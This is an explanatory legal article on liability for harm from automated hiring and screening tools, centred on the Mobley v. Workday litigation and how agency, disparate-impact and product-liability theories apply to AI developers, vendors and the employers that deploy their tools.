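# Who Is Liable When Automated Decisions Harm People: AI Developers, Vendors and the Businesses That Use Their Systems

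## The parties to an automated decision and the legal terms

Businesses and public bodies use software to screen job applicants, score tenants, review insurance claims and talk to customers. When one of these systems harms someone, liability law determines whether the organization that used the system, the company that sold it, the company that built the underlying model, or several of them are liable. Most of the court cases so far are American. No single federal statute governs liability for these systems, so judges apply older law (civil rights statutes, agency, negligence, product liability) to decisions to which several companies contributed. Most of the rulings also come from early in a lawsuit, before the facts have been tested, so they support only limited conclusions.

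### One application and the companies behind it

Take a payroll clerk, aged 54, who applies online for a job at a hospital group and finds a rejection email the next morning.

The developer is the company that builds an AI model or system. Here, it trained a general-purpose language model, chose the training data and wrote the terms on which other companies may use the model. It does not know of the clerk or the hospital, and it may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring unless a customer has told it.

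The vendor, the company that sells or operates an AI system for other businesses, built a résumé-screening tool on top of that model. One company can be both developer and vendor. The vendor decided what the tool compares and what separates a good match from a poor one. Court records in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a large supplier of hiring software, describe an example of such a tool. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one Workday feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, measures how well they match, and gives the employer a result of "strong," "good," "fair," "low," "pending" or "unable to score." Workday can see which customers have switched on its AI features. It also hosts the applicants' data, though its contracts forbid it to look at confidential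 personal data unless a court orders it to.

The hospital is the deployer, meaning the business or public body that uses the system to make decisions about people. It wrote the job posting, turned the tool on and chose how much weight to give the results. Workday told the court that its customers can use its AI features, ignore them or switch them off. The hospital knows whom it interviewed and hired, but it usually can't see why the tool rated one person "good" and another "low." Its recruiter sees even less, perhaps a list of 300 names with a label next to each, and has to decide which files to open.

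The clerk has only one email, and she does not know whether software scored her application, whose software it was, or how the other applicants fared. To show that the tool disadvantages older people, she would need each applicant's score, age and outcome, and no single party in the chain necessarily holds all three. Quite possibly nobody recorded ages, though the judge in the Workday case thought that graduation year could often serve as a substitute.

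### Who can be liable, and on what basis

A party is directly liable for its own breach of the law and vicariously liable for a breach by someone acting for it. If the hospital adopts a test that unlawfully screens out older people, it is directly liable, no matter who wrote the test. If its recruiter rejects the clerk's application because he dislikes working with older people, the hospital is vicariously liable for what he did.

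The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, applied both ideas to hiring software in *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance concerning Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII is the main federal statute against job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The agency wrote that an employer may be responsible for a discriminatory selection procedure that an outside vendor developed, and for the acts of a vendor it has authorized to act on its behalf. Asking the vendor for reassurance is sensible, but the employer could still be liable if the vendor's own assessment turns out to be wrong. The guidance never had the force of law, and the agency has since removed it from its website.

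In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. (The legal term is unrelated to the AI programs that software companies call "agents.") An independent contractor agrees to deliver a result and controls how it does the work, and the company that hires it is not normally liable for its negligence. A party can be both, as an outside lawyer is for a client. So a contract that describes the vendor as an independent contractor does not settle whether the vendor acted as the hospital's agent when its tool turned the clerk down. Agency normally makes the principal liable for what the agent does, but the plaintiff in *Mobley* uses it to try to hold the agent itself liable. See and Tyman (2024) explain in *Mobley v. Workday* that the judge allowed this theory of direct vendor liability to proceed.

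To prove negligence, the clerk would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and harmed her as a result, for example by selling the tool without ever checking its results by age. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove carelessness. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green explained in April 2026 that a plaintiff must prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although claims about design or missing warnings can still require a court to consider reasonableness. Strict liability is available only if a court treats the software as a product, and courts have not agreed on whether it is one.

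An indemnity is a contract promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. It does not change who broke the law. If the vendor has promised to indemnify the hospital, the clerk can still sue the hospital and collect from it. The hospital can then recover that money from the vendor, but only as much as the vendor is able to pay.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. The hospital would commit it by having the tool reject everyone who finished school before 2000 because a manager wants a younger office. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. The clerk could claim disparate impact if nobody considered age but the tool marked down résumés that list older payroll programs, and most of the people who list them are over 40. Plaintiffs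 who challenge screening software rely heavily on disparate impact because they seldom have evidence that anyone meant the tool to exclude them.

The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs to which neither was significantly related. Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives federal agencies legal advice, sets out the resulting three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

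1. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. A gap in the final hiring numbers is not enough, because something other than the tool may have produced it.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and "consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs equally well with less disparity.

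Software complicates the last step. The EEOC said in 2023 that developing an algorithmic tool may produce several versions of comparable effectiveness, and that failing to adopt a less discriminatory version considered during development may create liability. But the vendor tested those versions, and the hospital may never have learned that they existed, so it is hard to say that the hospital refused one.

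How much the employer must prove at the second step is in dispute. Under the 2023 guidance, an employer could meet the standard by showing that the procedure is necessary to perform the particular job safely and efficiently. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that courts should presume that tests and similar requirements are job related. It reasons that a stricter standard pushes employers to balance their hiring by race to avoid lawsuits, and that the Constitution forbids the government to encourage such balancing. If a racial disparity were at issue, the hospital would need some evidence under the 2023 guidance that knowing a newer payroll program is associated with doing the job well, while under the Office's reading a plausible connection would be enough.

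That opinion does not bind the courts. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that it lacks the force of law. The employment lawyer Christopher Patrick told SHRM, a human resources association, that private plaintiffs can still bring these claims. The opinion also does not affect the clerk's case, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address age.

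Age claims fall under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over. Under the regulations of EEOC (2019), an employer may favor an older person over a younger one, even when the younger one is past 40. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under this statute in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the employer has an easier defense, which EEOC's *Disparate Impact and Reasonable Factors Other Than Age* (2012) addresses. The employer must prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but does not have to prove business necessity, and there is no separate third step at which the plaintiff can win by showing a better alternative. Courts disagree on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the statute. The federal appeals court in Chicago held in *Kleber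 v. CareFusion* (2019) that they cannot.

### The four-fifths rule

Lawyers and vendors often begin by comparing selection rates. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply to the hospital, and 50 of the younger and 30 of the older applicants advance to an interview based on the tool's results. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.6. This is below 0.8, so the result fails the four-fifths rule. It would have passed if at least 40 older applicants had advanced.

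The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic groups but expressly exclude the age statute, so the calculation is only an informal benchmark in the clerk's case.

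It is also rough. In *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the agencies call it a "rule of thumb" and say they did not intend it as a legal definition. It can raise a false alarm when numbers are small. If 5 of 10 younger and 3 of 10 older applicants advance, the ratio is again 0.6, but the groups would be equal if one place went to an older applicant instead of a younger one. With 100 applicants in each group and the same rates, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000 if age made no difference.

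The rule can also miss a real problem. The agencies give the example of a ban on applicants with arrest records that would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people nationwide. The selection rates would be 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94, which easily passes the rule. But the ban excludes Hispanic applicants at two and a half times the rate of other white applicants, and the agencies would treat it as having an adverse impact. Popular screening software handles very large numbers of applicants, so the main error to watch for there is missing a real problem.

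Passing or failing the rule therefore does not settle whether an employer broke the law. Even a large and statistically solid gap does not show what caused it or whether the employer can justify it. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360, October 2026) reported that a proposal to rescind the Guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove an official benchmark but would not change the statutes under which people sue.

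### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

A motion to dismiss is a request to end a case early. The judge decides it assuming that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. If the clerk alleges that the vendor's tool rejected her and the judge denies the motion, the judge has found that she would have a legal claim if the tool did reject her, but has not decided whether it did. If the judge grants the motion, her complaint fails even if its factual allegations are true, though judges often let plaintiffs file an improved one.

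The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Group lawsuits over federal age claims are collective actions, which each member must choose to join, so potential members need to be told about the case. At preliminary certification, the judge decides whether the proposed members are similar enough to proceed together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quoting an appeals court, called the standard "loosely akin to a plausibility standard." The only consequence of certification at this stage is that potential members receive a court-approved notice. After discovery, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the group, and the judge then examines the evidence more closely.

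Summary judgment is the first point at which a judge can decide a case on the evidence. The judge grants it, and one side wins without a trial, when the record leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. A denial means only that there is something for a trial to resolve.

Many cases settle before then. A settlement is a contract in which the defendant agrees to pay or to change its practices, usually without admitting anything. No court finds that anyone broke the law. The amount may reflect the cost of litigation as much as the strength of the claim.

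A verdict is a jury's finding after hearing the evidence. It binds the parties but not other courts, and the trial judge or an appeals court can overturn it. In March 2026, a California jury found for a young woman who blamed the design of social media platforms for her addiction and depression. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green called the verdict a watershed "whatever its appellate fate."

There are five competing positions on what the vendor owes someone like the clerk. The first is that a vendor can be the employer's agent and liable as one. The second, which vendors take, is that they supply a tool and the deployer is responsible for how it uses that tool. The third is that whoever scores people owes them duties directly, rather than through the employer. The fourth is that an AI system is a product and its maker is liable for defects. The fifth is that federal law shields the provider,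 either through the First Amendment's protection of speech or through Section 230, under which an online service does not count as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

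## The view that a vendor can be the employer's agent

If the hospital had paid an outside recruiter to read applications and reject applicants, few lawyers would hesitate to call that recruiter its agent. The argument for treating a software vendor the same way is that the hospital has given it the same job, and that federal discrimination law makes an employer's agents liable if they discriminate in doing it. Most of the judicial reasoning on this point comes from orders by one trial judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, in *Mobley v. Workday*. The case has not gone to trial, and no appeals court has reviewed her reading of the word "agent."

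### A complaint that named no employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. By the time he sued on February 21, 2023, he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs through Workday and received no offers, the employment law blog Law and the Workplace reported in *Applicant Files Class Action Suit Over Alleged AI Tool Discrimination in Hiring* (2023).

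He sued only Workday, though he could have sued the companies that turned him down. Each employer could have given an ordinary reason for its one rejection, but Workday was the only company involved in all of them.

The choice created a legal difficulty because the statutes regulate employers and employment agencies and do not mention software companies. Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint on January 19, 2024. Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, explain that Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday "procured" employees for anyone. He had said little about the application process beyond the fact that he applied and got no offers. He also had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday,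 Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). This mattered because the agency theory depends on which of these the tools applied.

Mobley first argued that Workday was an agent as a fallback, in his opposition brief and at the hearing, along with a theory that it was an "indirect employer." The judge let him amend the complaint to include both theories. The amended complaint, filed on February 20, 2024, covered more than 100 job applications and included much more detail. He alleged that he had applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., and that Hewlett Packard had turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there.

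### Three routes in the EEOC's brief

On April 9, 2024, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, apparently its first about bias in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency*. The agency took no position on whether his allegations were accurate, but its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) argued that if they were true, the statutes covered Workday in three ways.

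They began with the employment agency theory, on which Mobley had already lost once. They argued that screening candidates and referring some of them to an employer is traditional employment agency work, even when the candidates have already applied. They cited an older case in which a county personnel board examined and interviewed an applicant for assistant town clerk, then put her on a list for the town to consider. The court in that case had no doubt that the board was an employment agency.

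The indirect employer theory comes from *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973). A hospital had blocked a male nurse from reaching female patients who wanted to employ him, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the hospital could be liable even though it was not his employer and would not become one. Liability under this theory depends on power over access to a job. Workday objected that it does not control its customers, who can leave whenever they like, and the EEOC answered that the hospital did not control its patients either.

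The brief's agency argument relied on delegation. If Workday's system could reject a candidate before the employer considered the application, Workday had the final say on that candidate. The EEOC also cited its own 2023 guidance, under which a vendor may be an agent when the employer relies on the results of a selection procedure that the vendor administers for it. That test is broad because an employer can rely on a score without letting the vendor reject anyone.

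### The July 2024 ruling, step by step

On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agency argument, rejected the employment agency argument and left the indirect employer argument undecided (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*).

She started from the definitions of "employer" in Title VII, the age statute and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Each definition covers a business above a certain size (15 employees, or 20 for age claims) and "any agent" of that business. Each statute forbids employers to discriminate, so an employer's agent is also forbidden to discriminate, and the person harmed can sue the agent itself.

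Workday answered that the words "any agent" only make employers liable for what their agents do. Its lawyers first made this argument at the hearing, and the judge ruled that it came too late but also rejected it on the merits. In its written brief, Workday had disputed only whether Mobley alleged enough facts, not whether an agent can be liable when an employer delegates traditional functions to it. The most important legal question in the case was therefore not fully argued, and another court may take that into account when deciding how much weight to give the ruling.

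The next step was to show that employers had delegated a traditional function of theirs to Workday. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview, and those decisions are close to the center of what the statutes regulate, since they forbid an employer to "refuse to hire" for a prohibited reason. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed this work to its software. He quoted Workday's website, which advertised that the product could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward." The rejection emails sent in the middle of the night also made it plausible that no person had read his file.

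If delegating any task to a vendor made it an agent, too many vendors would qualify, because employers use software for nearly everything. Judge Lin therefore asked whether the software takes part in the hiring decision. Suppose an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and then filters out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer made the decision and the program only carried it out. The company that delivers the rejection emails is not an agent either. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way." The judge found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a decision to software from delegating it to a person.

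Judge Lin's strongest reason came from a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers that buy it do not know. The lawyer agreed that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination. She thought Congress had closed that gap by including agents in the definition of an employer.

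The judge dismissed the employment agency theory for good, on a narrower ground and against the EEOC's advice. The statutes define such an agency as one that regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer," and she took "procure" to mean finding candidates. Mobley had found the openings himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after deciding to apply.

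She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. Mobley had plausibly alleged that the tools could infer his race and age from his college and his graduation year, 1995. But he had alleged at most that Workday knew its tools had a discriminatory effect, which does not amount to intent. She said he could ask to restore these claims if discovery produced evidence of intent. The disparate impact claims went forward. One person's failed applications would normally be weak evidence of a disparity, but the judge reasoned that a hundred rejections through one vendor's platform resemble a hundred qualified applicants failing at a single employer.

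Judge Lin's statement in the order that "Workday does qualify as an agent" can mislead when quoted alone, because the same sentence makes this depend on what Mobley alleged about the tools. At this stage she had to assume his allegations were true. She did not find that Workday's software rejects anyone or that any customer relies on it.

### How far the older cases go

Judge Lin cited precedents for the idea that an employer's delegate can be liable, but they vary in strength. All the appellate decisions among them came from outside the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind her.

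The Supreme Court's support for this view comes from a footnote in *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a case about an employer that made women pay more than men into its pension plan. The Court remarked that an employer cannot escape responsibility by delegating discriminatory programs to "corporate shells," and added that Title VII applies to any agent of a covered employer. The footnote does not settle the question, because the Court was concerned with employers escaping liability and nobody had asked it to hold a separate company liable.

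*Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982) comes closer. An outside administrator calculated retirement benefits with mortality tables that gave men larger payments. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the administrator was covered because the employer had delegated its responsibility for benefits. The Supreme Court vacated the decision on other grounds in 1983, and the appeals court reinstated it with changes the next year, according to the EEOC's citation. Judge Lin wrote that if software vendors were exempt, as Workday argued, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer an automated system that used the same tables.

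The general rule she applied comes from *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984). The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court in Atlanta, said in that case that a third party counts as an employer when the employer has delegated to it control over traditional rights such as hiring or firing.

Workday's best case was *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), where the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents under Title VII or the age statute. The court reasoned that Congress had exempted small businesses, so it could hardly have meant to expose individual employees to liability. It added that suing supervisors was unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay for their conduct will soon correct it. Judge Lin found that neither reason fits a large vendor. Workday is not an individual of limited means, and nobody had alleged that its customers keep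 it or its tools under "tight control." That is enough to distinguish *Miller*, but it also makes it harder to call Workday an agent in the ordinary legal sense, since an agent is supposed to be under the principal's control.

### Everyone who was not recommended

When Mobley asked in 2025 to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, Workday argued that the proposed group had no members because Workday does not recommend or screen out anybody. It said its system cannot reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted preliminary certification on May 16, 2025, reasoning that Mobley's theory was about taking part in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection. An applicant could belong to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was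 not a recommendation to hire (a "low" match score might be enough), and either the employer received that result or the system rejected the person automatically.

She kept the spreadsheet exception, so the group excludes people whom the software sorted only by criteria the employer had chosen. Her ruling decided who may receive notice, but it did not hold that passing a low score to a recruiter makes a vendor an agent.

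Reports on this order often cite the figure 1.1 billion. It comes from a Workday court filing, quoted by the judge, which said that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period at issue, beginning in September 2020. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, describes the applications as "processed," which would include successful ones. Either way, the figure counts applications rather than people, and more than 100 of them are Mobley's. The judge called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on the group, such as the requirement that an employer had turned the AI features on. Workday guessed that the number of people was "hundreds of millions."

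The group grew again on July 29, 2025, when Judge Lin ordered that it include applicants scored by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired in April 2024. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* dates the order July 7, but the docket entries below it give the later date.) PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* describes two features. Spotlight matches candidates to job requisitions, and Fetch looks for existing employees or previously unsuccessful candidates who might suit a different role. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product on separate technology with materially different scoring, but Judge Lin left the differences between the algorithms for a later stage. According to Chang, Workday may leave a customer out only if it can show that the AI features gave that customer no scores or rankings,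 or that they played no part in how it scored or screened applicants. The test is therefore what the software did in the hiring process, whichever company wrote it.

### The 2026 orders and California law

By 2026 three more named plaintiffs had joined, and the complaint included claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On March 6, Judge Lin issued an order that some press reports called a win for Workday and others called a loss. Heather Bussing, a lawyer who read the order because the coverage made no sense to her, summed it up as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

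The judge allowed the age claims to proceed, the trade publication HR Dive reported. She rejected Workday's arguments that the age statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and that an earlier decision in applicants' favor had lost its basis when the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to federal agencies on ambiguous statutes. She dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to amend them. MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims over AI hiring* (2026) adds that she refused to strike allegations about recruitment, promotion and retention.

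The plaintiffs had not connected the events behind their California claims to California. They refiled, alleging that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools at its California headquarters and that the screening happens there. On June 22 Judge Lin let the claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she did not regard this as applying California law outside the state, because the alleged wrongdoing took place inside it, wherever the applicant lives. If that reasoning holds up, an applicant in Ohio who is rejected by an Ohio employer might be able to sue a vendor under California law because the vendor runs its software from California, where many software vendors are based.

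She also dismissed two additions to the complaint because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to make them. One was a claim by a plaintiff, Rowe, that the tools disadvantaged her as an Asian American. The other was a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff. She did not rule on the merits of either.

The June order depended on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023). Job applicants had sued a company that carried out medical screenings for employers, alleging that it asked intrusive questions unrelated to the work. The California Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable under the state act when it carries out regulated activities as an employer's agent. After reviewing the federal cases, it concluded that an agent "can, under certain circumstances, appropriately bear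 direct liability" under federal law too. The EEOC quoted those words in its brief. A state court's reading of a federal statute does not bind federal judges, though they may find it persuasive.

Workday argued that it could not be liable as an agent under the California act unless its customers were liable as well. Maatman and colleagues explain that the judge, relying on *Raines*, held that the vendor is liable for its own conduct. In 2024, Mobley had also accused Workday under the California act of aiding and abetting its customers, but that claim failed because he had not identified an employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew about the discrimination. A direct claim against an agent does not require the plaintiff to do either.

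California has also adopted a version of this view in its regulations. The Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, define an agent as any person who acts on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly," to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercises. As Chang quotes them, the rules apply even when the activity is carried out "in whole or in part through the use of an automated decision system." The definition closely fits a résumé-screening vendor, but it leaves open what counts as exercising the function, so a vendor can still argue that it only supplied information to the people who exercised it.

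### Whether the common law supports the theory

Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit on the question of age claims by applicants. Judge Lin refused, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page recorded on July 6, 2026. When a higher court reviews the case, the agency theory will need legal support that does not depend on the EEOC. The EEOC has withdrawn its 2023 guidance, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided two weeks before the July 2024 order, judges must find the best reading of a statute for themselves.

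Chang, a research fellow at New York University's U.S.-Asia Law Institute, argues that this foundation already exists. Judge Lin did not defer to the EEOC in the July 2024 order. In fact, she rejected on the same day the reading of "employment agency" that the EEOC had argued first and at greatest length. Congress did not define "agent" in Title VII. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), a dispute over who counts as an "employee" under the federal pension statute, a unanimous Supreme Court said that when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning without defining it, courts should assume Congress intended that meaning unless the statute indicates otherwise. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow, sets out the common-law meaning of "agent."

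Under the Restatement, agency requires that the principal show it agrees to have the agent act for it, that the agent act on the principal's behalf and be subject to its control, and that the agent agree or simply do what was asked. The elements other than control cause little trouble. The hospital shows its agreement by signing a subscription contract and uploading its job posting, the tool sorts applicants for the hospital's purposes, and the vendor agrees by performing the service.

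Control is the difficult element. The hospital cannot see the vendor's rules or supervise the software while it works, so a vendor such as Workday can argue that it is an independent contractor delivering a finished product. Chang answers, citing the Restatement's commentary, that a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgment, and that a right to control exists even if the principal never uses it. On this view, the employer delegates the moment-to-moment screening but keeps enough power over the vendor to be its principal, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion."

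Agency also requires less control than employment does, which helps the argument. Chang cites a 2020 decision of the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, which contrasted the "minimal level of control" that creates an agency with the much more intrusive control that makes an agent an employee. The clerk would need only the lower level, because the statute makes any agent liable, whether or not the agent is an employee.

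Judge Lin's order cites neither *Darden* nor the Restatement. Chang reads the common-law argument into the judge's reasoning, but the two differ on control. The *Williams* rule requires that the employer gave away control of a function, while the Restatement requires that the employer kept control over whoever performs it. A vendor with complete freedom to reject applicants would easily satisfy the *Williams* rule but might fail the Restatement's test. *Darden* therefore gives the theory a firmer basis in the statutory text but adds an element, the employer's retained control, that Mobley has not yet had to prove.

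Chang's essay also makes too much of the agreement among the judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers. It counts them as three independent drafters and treats their agreement as strong evidence for the idea they share. But the regulators and lawyers were not meaningfully independent of the judge, since the regulators finalized their definition after the July 2024 order and Mobley's lawyers had every reason to follow the wording of a ruling they had won.

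### Whether an off switch is control

According to Chang, an employer keeps its right of control through its powers to end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. Some of these powers are much stronger evidence of control than others.

The hospital's power to end the contract is almost no evidence that the vendor is its agent, because any customer can stop paying any supplier, including the email provider that Judge Lin said is not an agent. The power to switch a feature off is only slightly better evidence. It lets the hospital decide whether to use the tool, but not how the tool rates the payroll clerk. Under the Restatement, a principal can give its agent interim instructions, and "stop" barely counts as one.

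Reconfiguring the software comes closer to directing an agent. If the hospital can tell the vendor to disregard graduation dates, or to stop marking people down for experience with older payroll programs, and the vendor has to comply, then the hospital directs the work much as it would direct a recruiter. Whether customers have that power depends on their contracts and on the product's settings, and no ruling has examined either. The plaintiffs say Workday has more than 10,000 business customers, and a company that sells the same tool to that many has good reason to refuse individual requests. But if the hospital's instructions determine every result, the software is only applying the hospital's criteria, and the vendor is in the same position as the spreadsheet maker. The theory therefore works only where the employer can direct the vendor and the vendor still has something left to decide.

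A right to audit amounts to control only if the vendor must fix what the audit finds. Without that duty, the hospital could count how many older applicants received a "low" rating and still have no way to change the next rating.

It is less clear whether the power to override a score gives an employer control over the vendor. A recruiter who can open any file and interview someone rated "low" controls what happens to that application, and under the Restatement the right counts however seldom she uses it. But being free to ignore advice is different from being able to direct the adviser. The override also weakens the claim that the employer delegated anything, because an employer that makes the final decision itself has not delegated it. Workday relies on this argument. After the June 2026 order, a spokesperson told HR Dive, "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes."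 If taken literally, the statement helps Workday on delegation but helps the plaintiffs on control. Chang would look at whether recruiters actually depart from the score. That is sensible, but a court would learn from it who made the decision and very little about who controls the vendor.

The comment about professional judgment supports the theory better than any of these powers. A lawyer is the client's agent even though the client cannot dictate how she reasons. But she must explain herself when asked, follow lawful instructions and put the client's interests first. The Restatement treats agency as a fiduciary relationship, which requires this kind of loyalty. It is doubtful that a company selling the same subscription to thousands of competing employers has taken on such a duty to each of them.

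On balance, an employer's powers to cancel the contract and switch off the tool should not be enough by themselves to make the vendor its agent, because nearly every supplier would then be an agent of its customers. The case for agency is much stronger when a vendor adjusts its tool to each employer's instructions, and a court that accepts the Tenth Circuit's "minimal" standard could well find enough control there. The common-law argument is weak for a vendor that offers one fixed model on take-it-or-leave-it terms, even if the model rejects many people.

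That result is odd, because the vendor nobody can direct may have the most influence over who gets hired. Other versions of the theory avoid it. A court that follows *Williams* can rely on delegation alone, as Judge Lin did. California's definition does not mention control, and in *Raines* the state's highest court expressly left open whether an employer's control over the agent's act matters. The indirect employer theory, which Judge Lin has not ruled on, requires only that the vendor stand between the applicant and the job, and the Ninth Circuit has long accepted it in other settings. It may be the federal theory best suited to an opaque screening tool.

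None of these theories obviously makes the company that trained the underlying model liable. Chang accepts that a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. The same reasoning probably applies to a developer that sells access to a vendor and has no dealings with the hospital. The payroll clerk could sue the hospital and, if Judge Lin is right, the vendor, but she would need another theory to sue the developer.

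## The view that the vendor supplies a tool and the deployer answers

Screening vendors argue that the payroll clerk should sue the hospital, because the hospital turned her down. They compare themselves to companies that sell spreadsheets or print employment tests. On this view, the employer can already be sued under discrimination law, and it chose the tool and can stop using it. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin has rejected most of the legal arguments Workday based on this view. The view has had more success in other cases, including a tenant-screening case that went through trial.

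### What the employer knows and controls

In a 2025 brief opposing notice to other applicants, Workday compared its recruiting software to Microsoft Word. It said that customers all buy the same product but use it as they like, deciding what applicants must submit and whom to hire. Some may read every application, while others may reject people in batches or open only the applications of candidates recommended by someone they know. Workday also said that recruiters can read any application, whatever the AI features show. It supported this account with its own declaration, which has not been tested at trial.

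The brief also explains how a rejection email could arrive in the middle of the night without any AI. An employer can write a rule that rejects everyone who says they will not relocate, and can set the software to send the email immediately or later. So although an email sent at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that no recruiter was working then, it only weakly supports the inference that Workday's algorithm made the decision. Judge Lin accepted that inference on a motion to dismiss, but a jury would not have to.

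The best argument for this view is that the employer has the facts needed to justify the tool's criteria. An employer can defend a practice that causes a disparity by showing that the job requires it. Suppose the tool marks the clerk down for listing an older payroll program. The hospital, unlike the vendor, knows whether its payroll office uses the newer one, how long a new clerk takes to learn it and what happens when paychecks go out late. If the vendor has to defend the practice alone, it must justify a requirement for a job it does not fill, and do the same for every other customer's jobs. The easier defense in age cases, a reasonable factor other than age, also depends largely on facts about the employer's business.

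The employer can also provide remedies that a vendor cannot. A court can order the hospital to hire the clerk or to change how it hires. A court can also make the vendor pay her or fix its tool, but the vendor cannot give her a job at the hospital.

The history of employment testing also supports the vendors' view. Companies sold employment tests long before anyone sold résumé-screening software, and the law made the employers that used those tests responsible for checking them. In *Griggs*, the plaintiffs sued Duke Power, which had bought its two aptitude tests from outside publishers. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, employers cannot rely on a test publisher's reputation or promotional literature in place of evidence that the test is valid.

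These are good reasons to keep the employer in the case, but weaker reasons to let the vendor out. A vendor that does not know what a payroll job requires is still rating people for it, and the employer may be unable to justify a rating that the vendor will not explain. The comparison with Word also does little to help Workday, because Word does not assess which applicants match the job. A court could hold both companies liable and let each defend the part it controls. Judge Lin has not had to decide how that would work. Epstein Becker Green pointed out after the July 2024 order that nobody had asked her to decide the extent of an employer's liability for relying on a vendor's software.

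### Whether the statutes cover a software vendor

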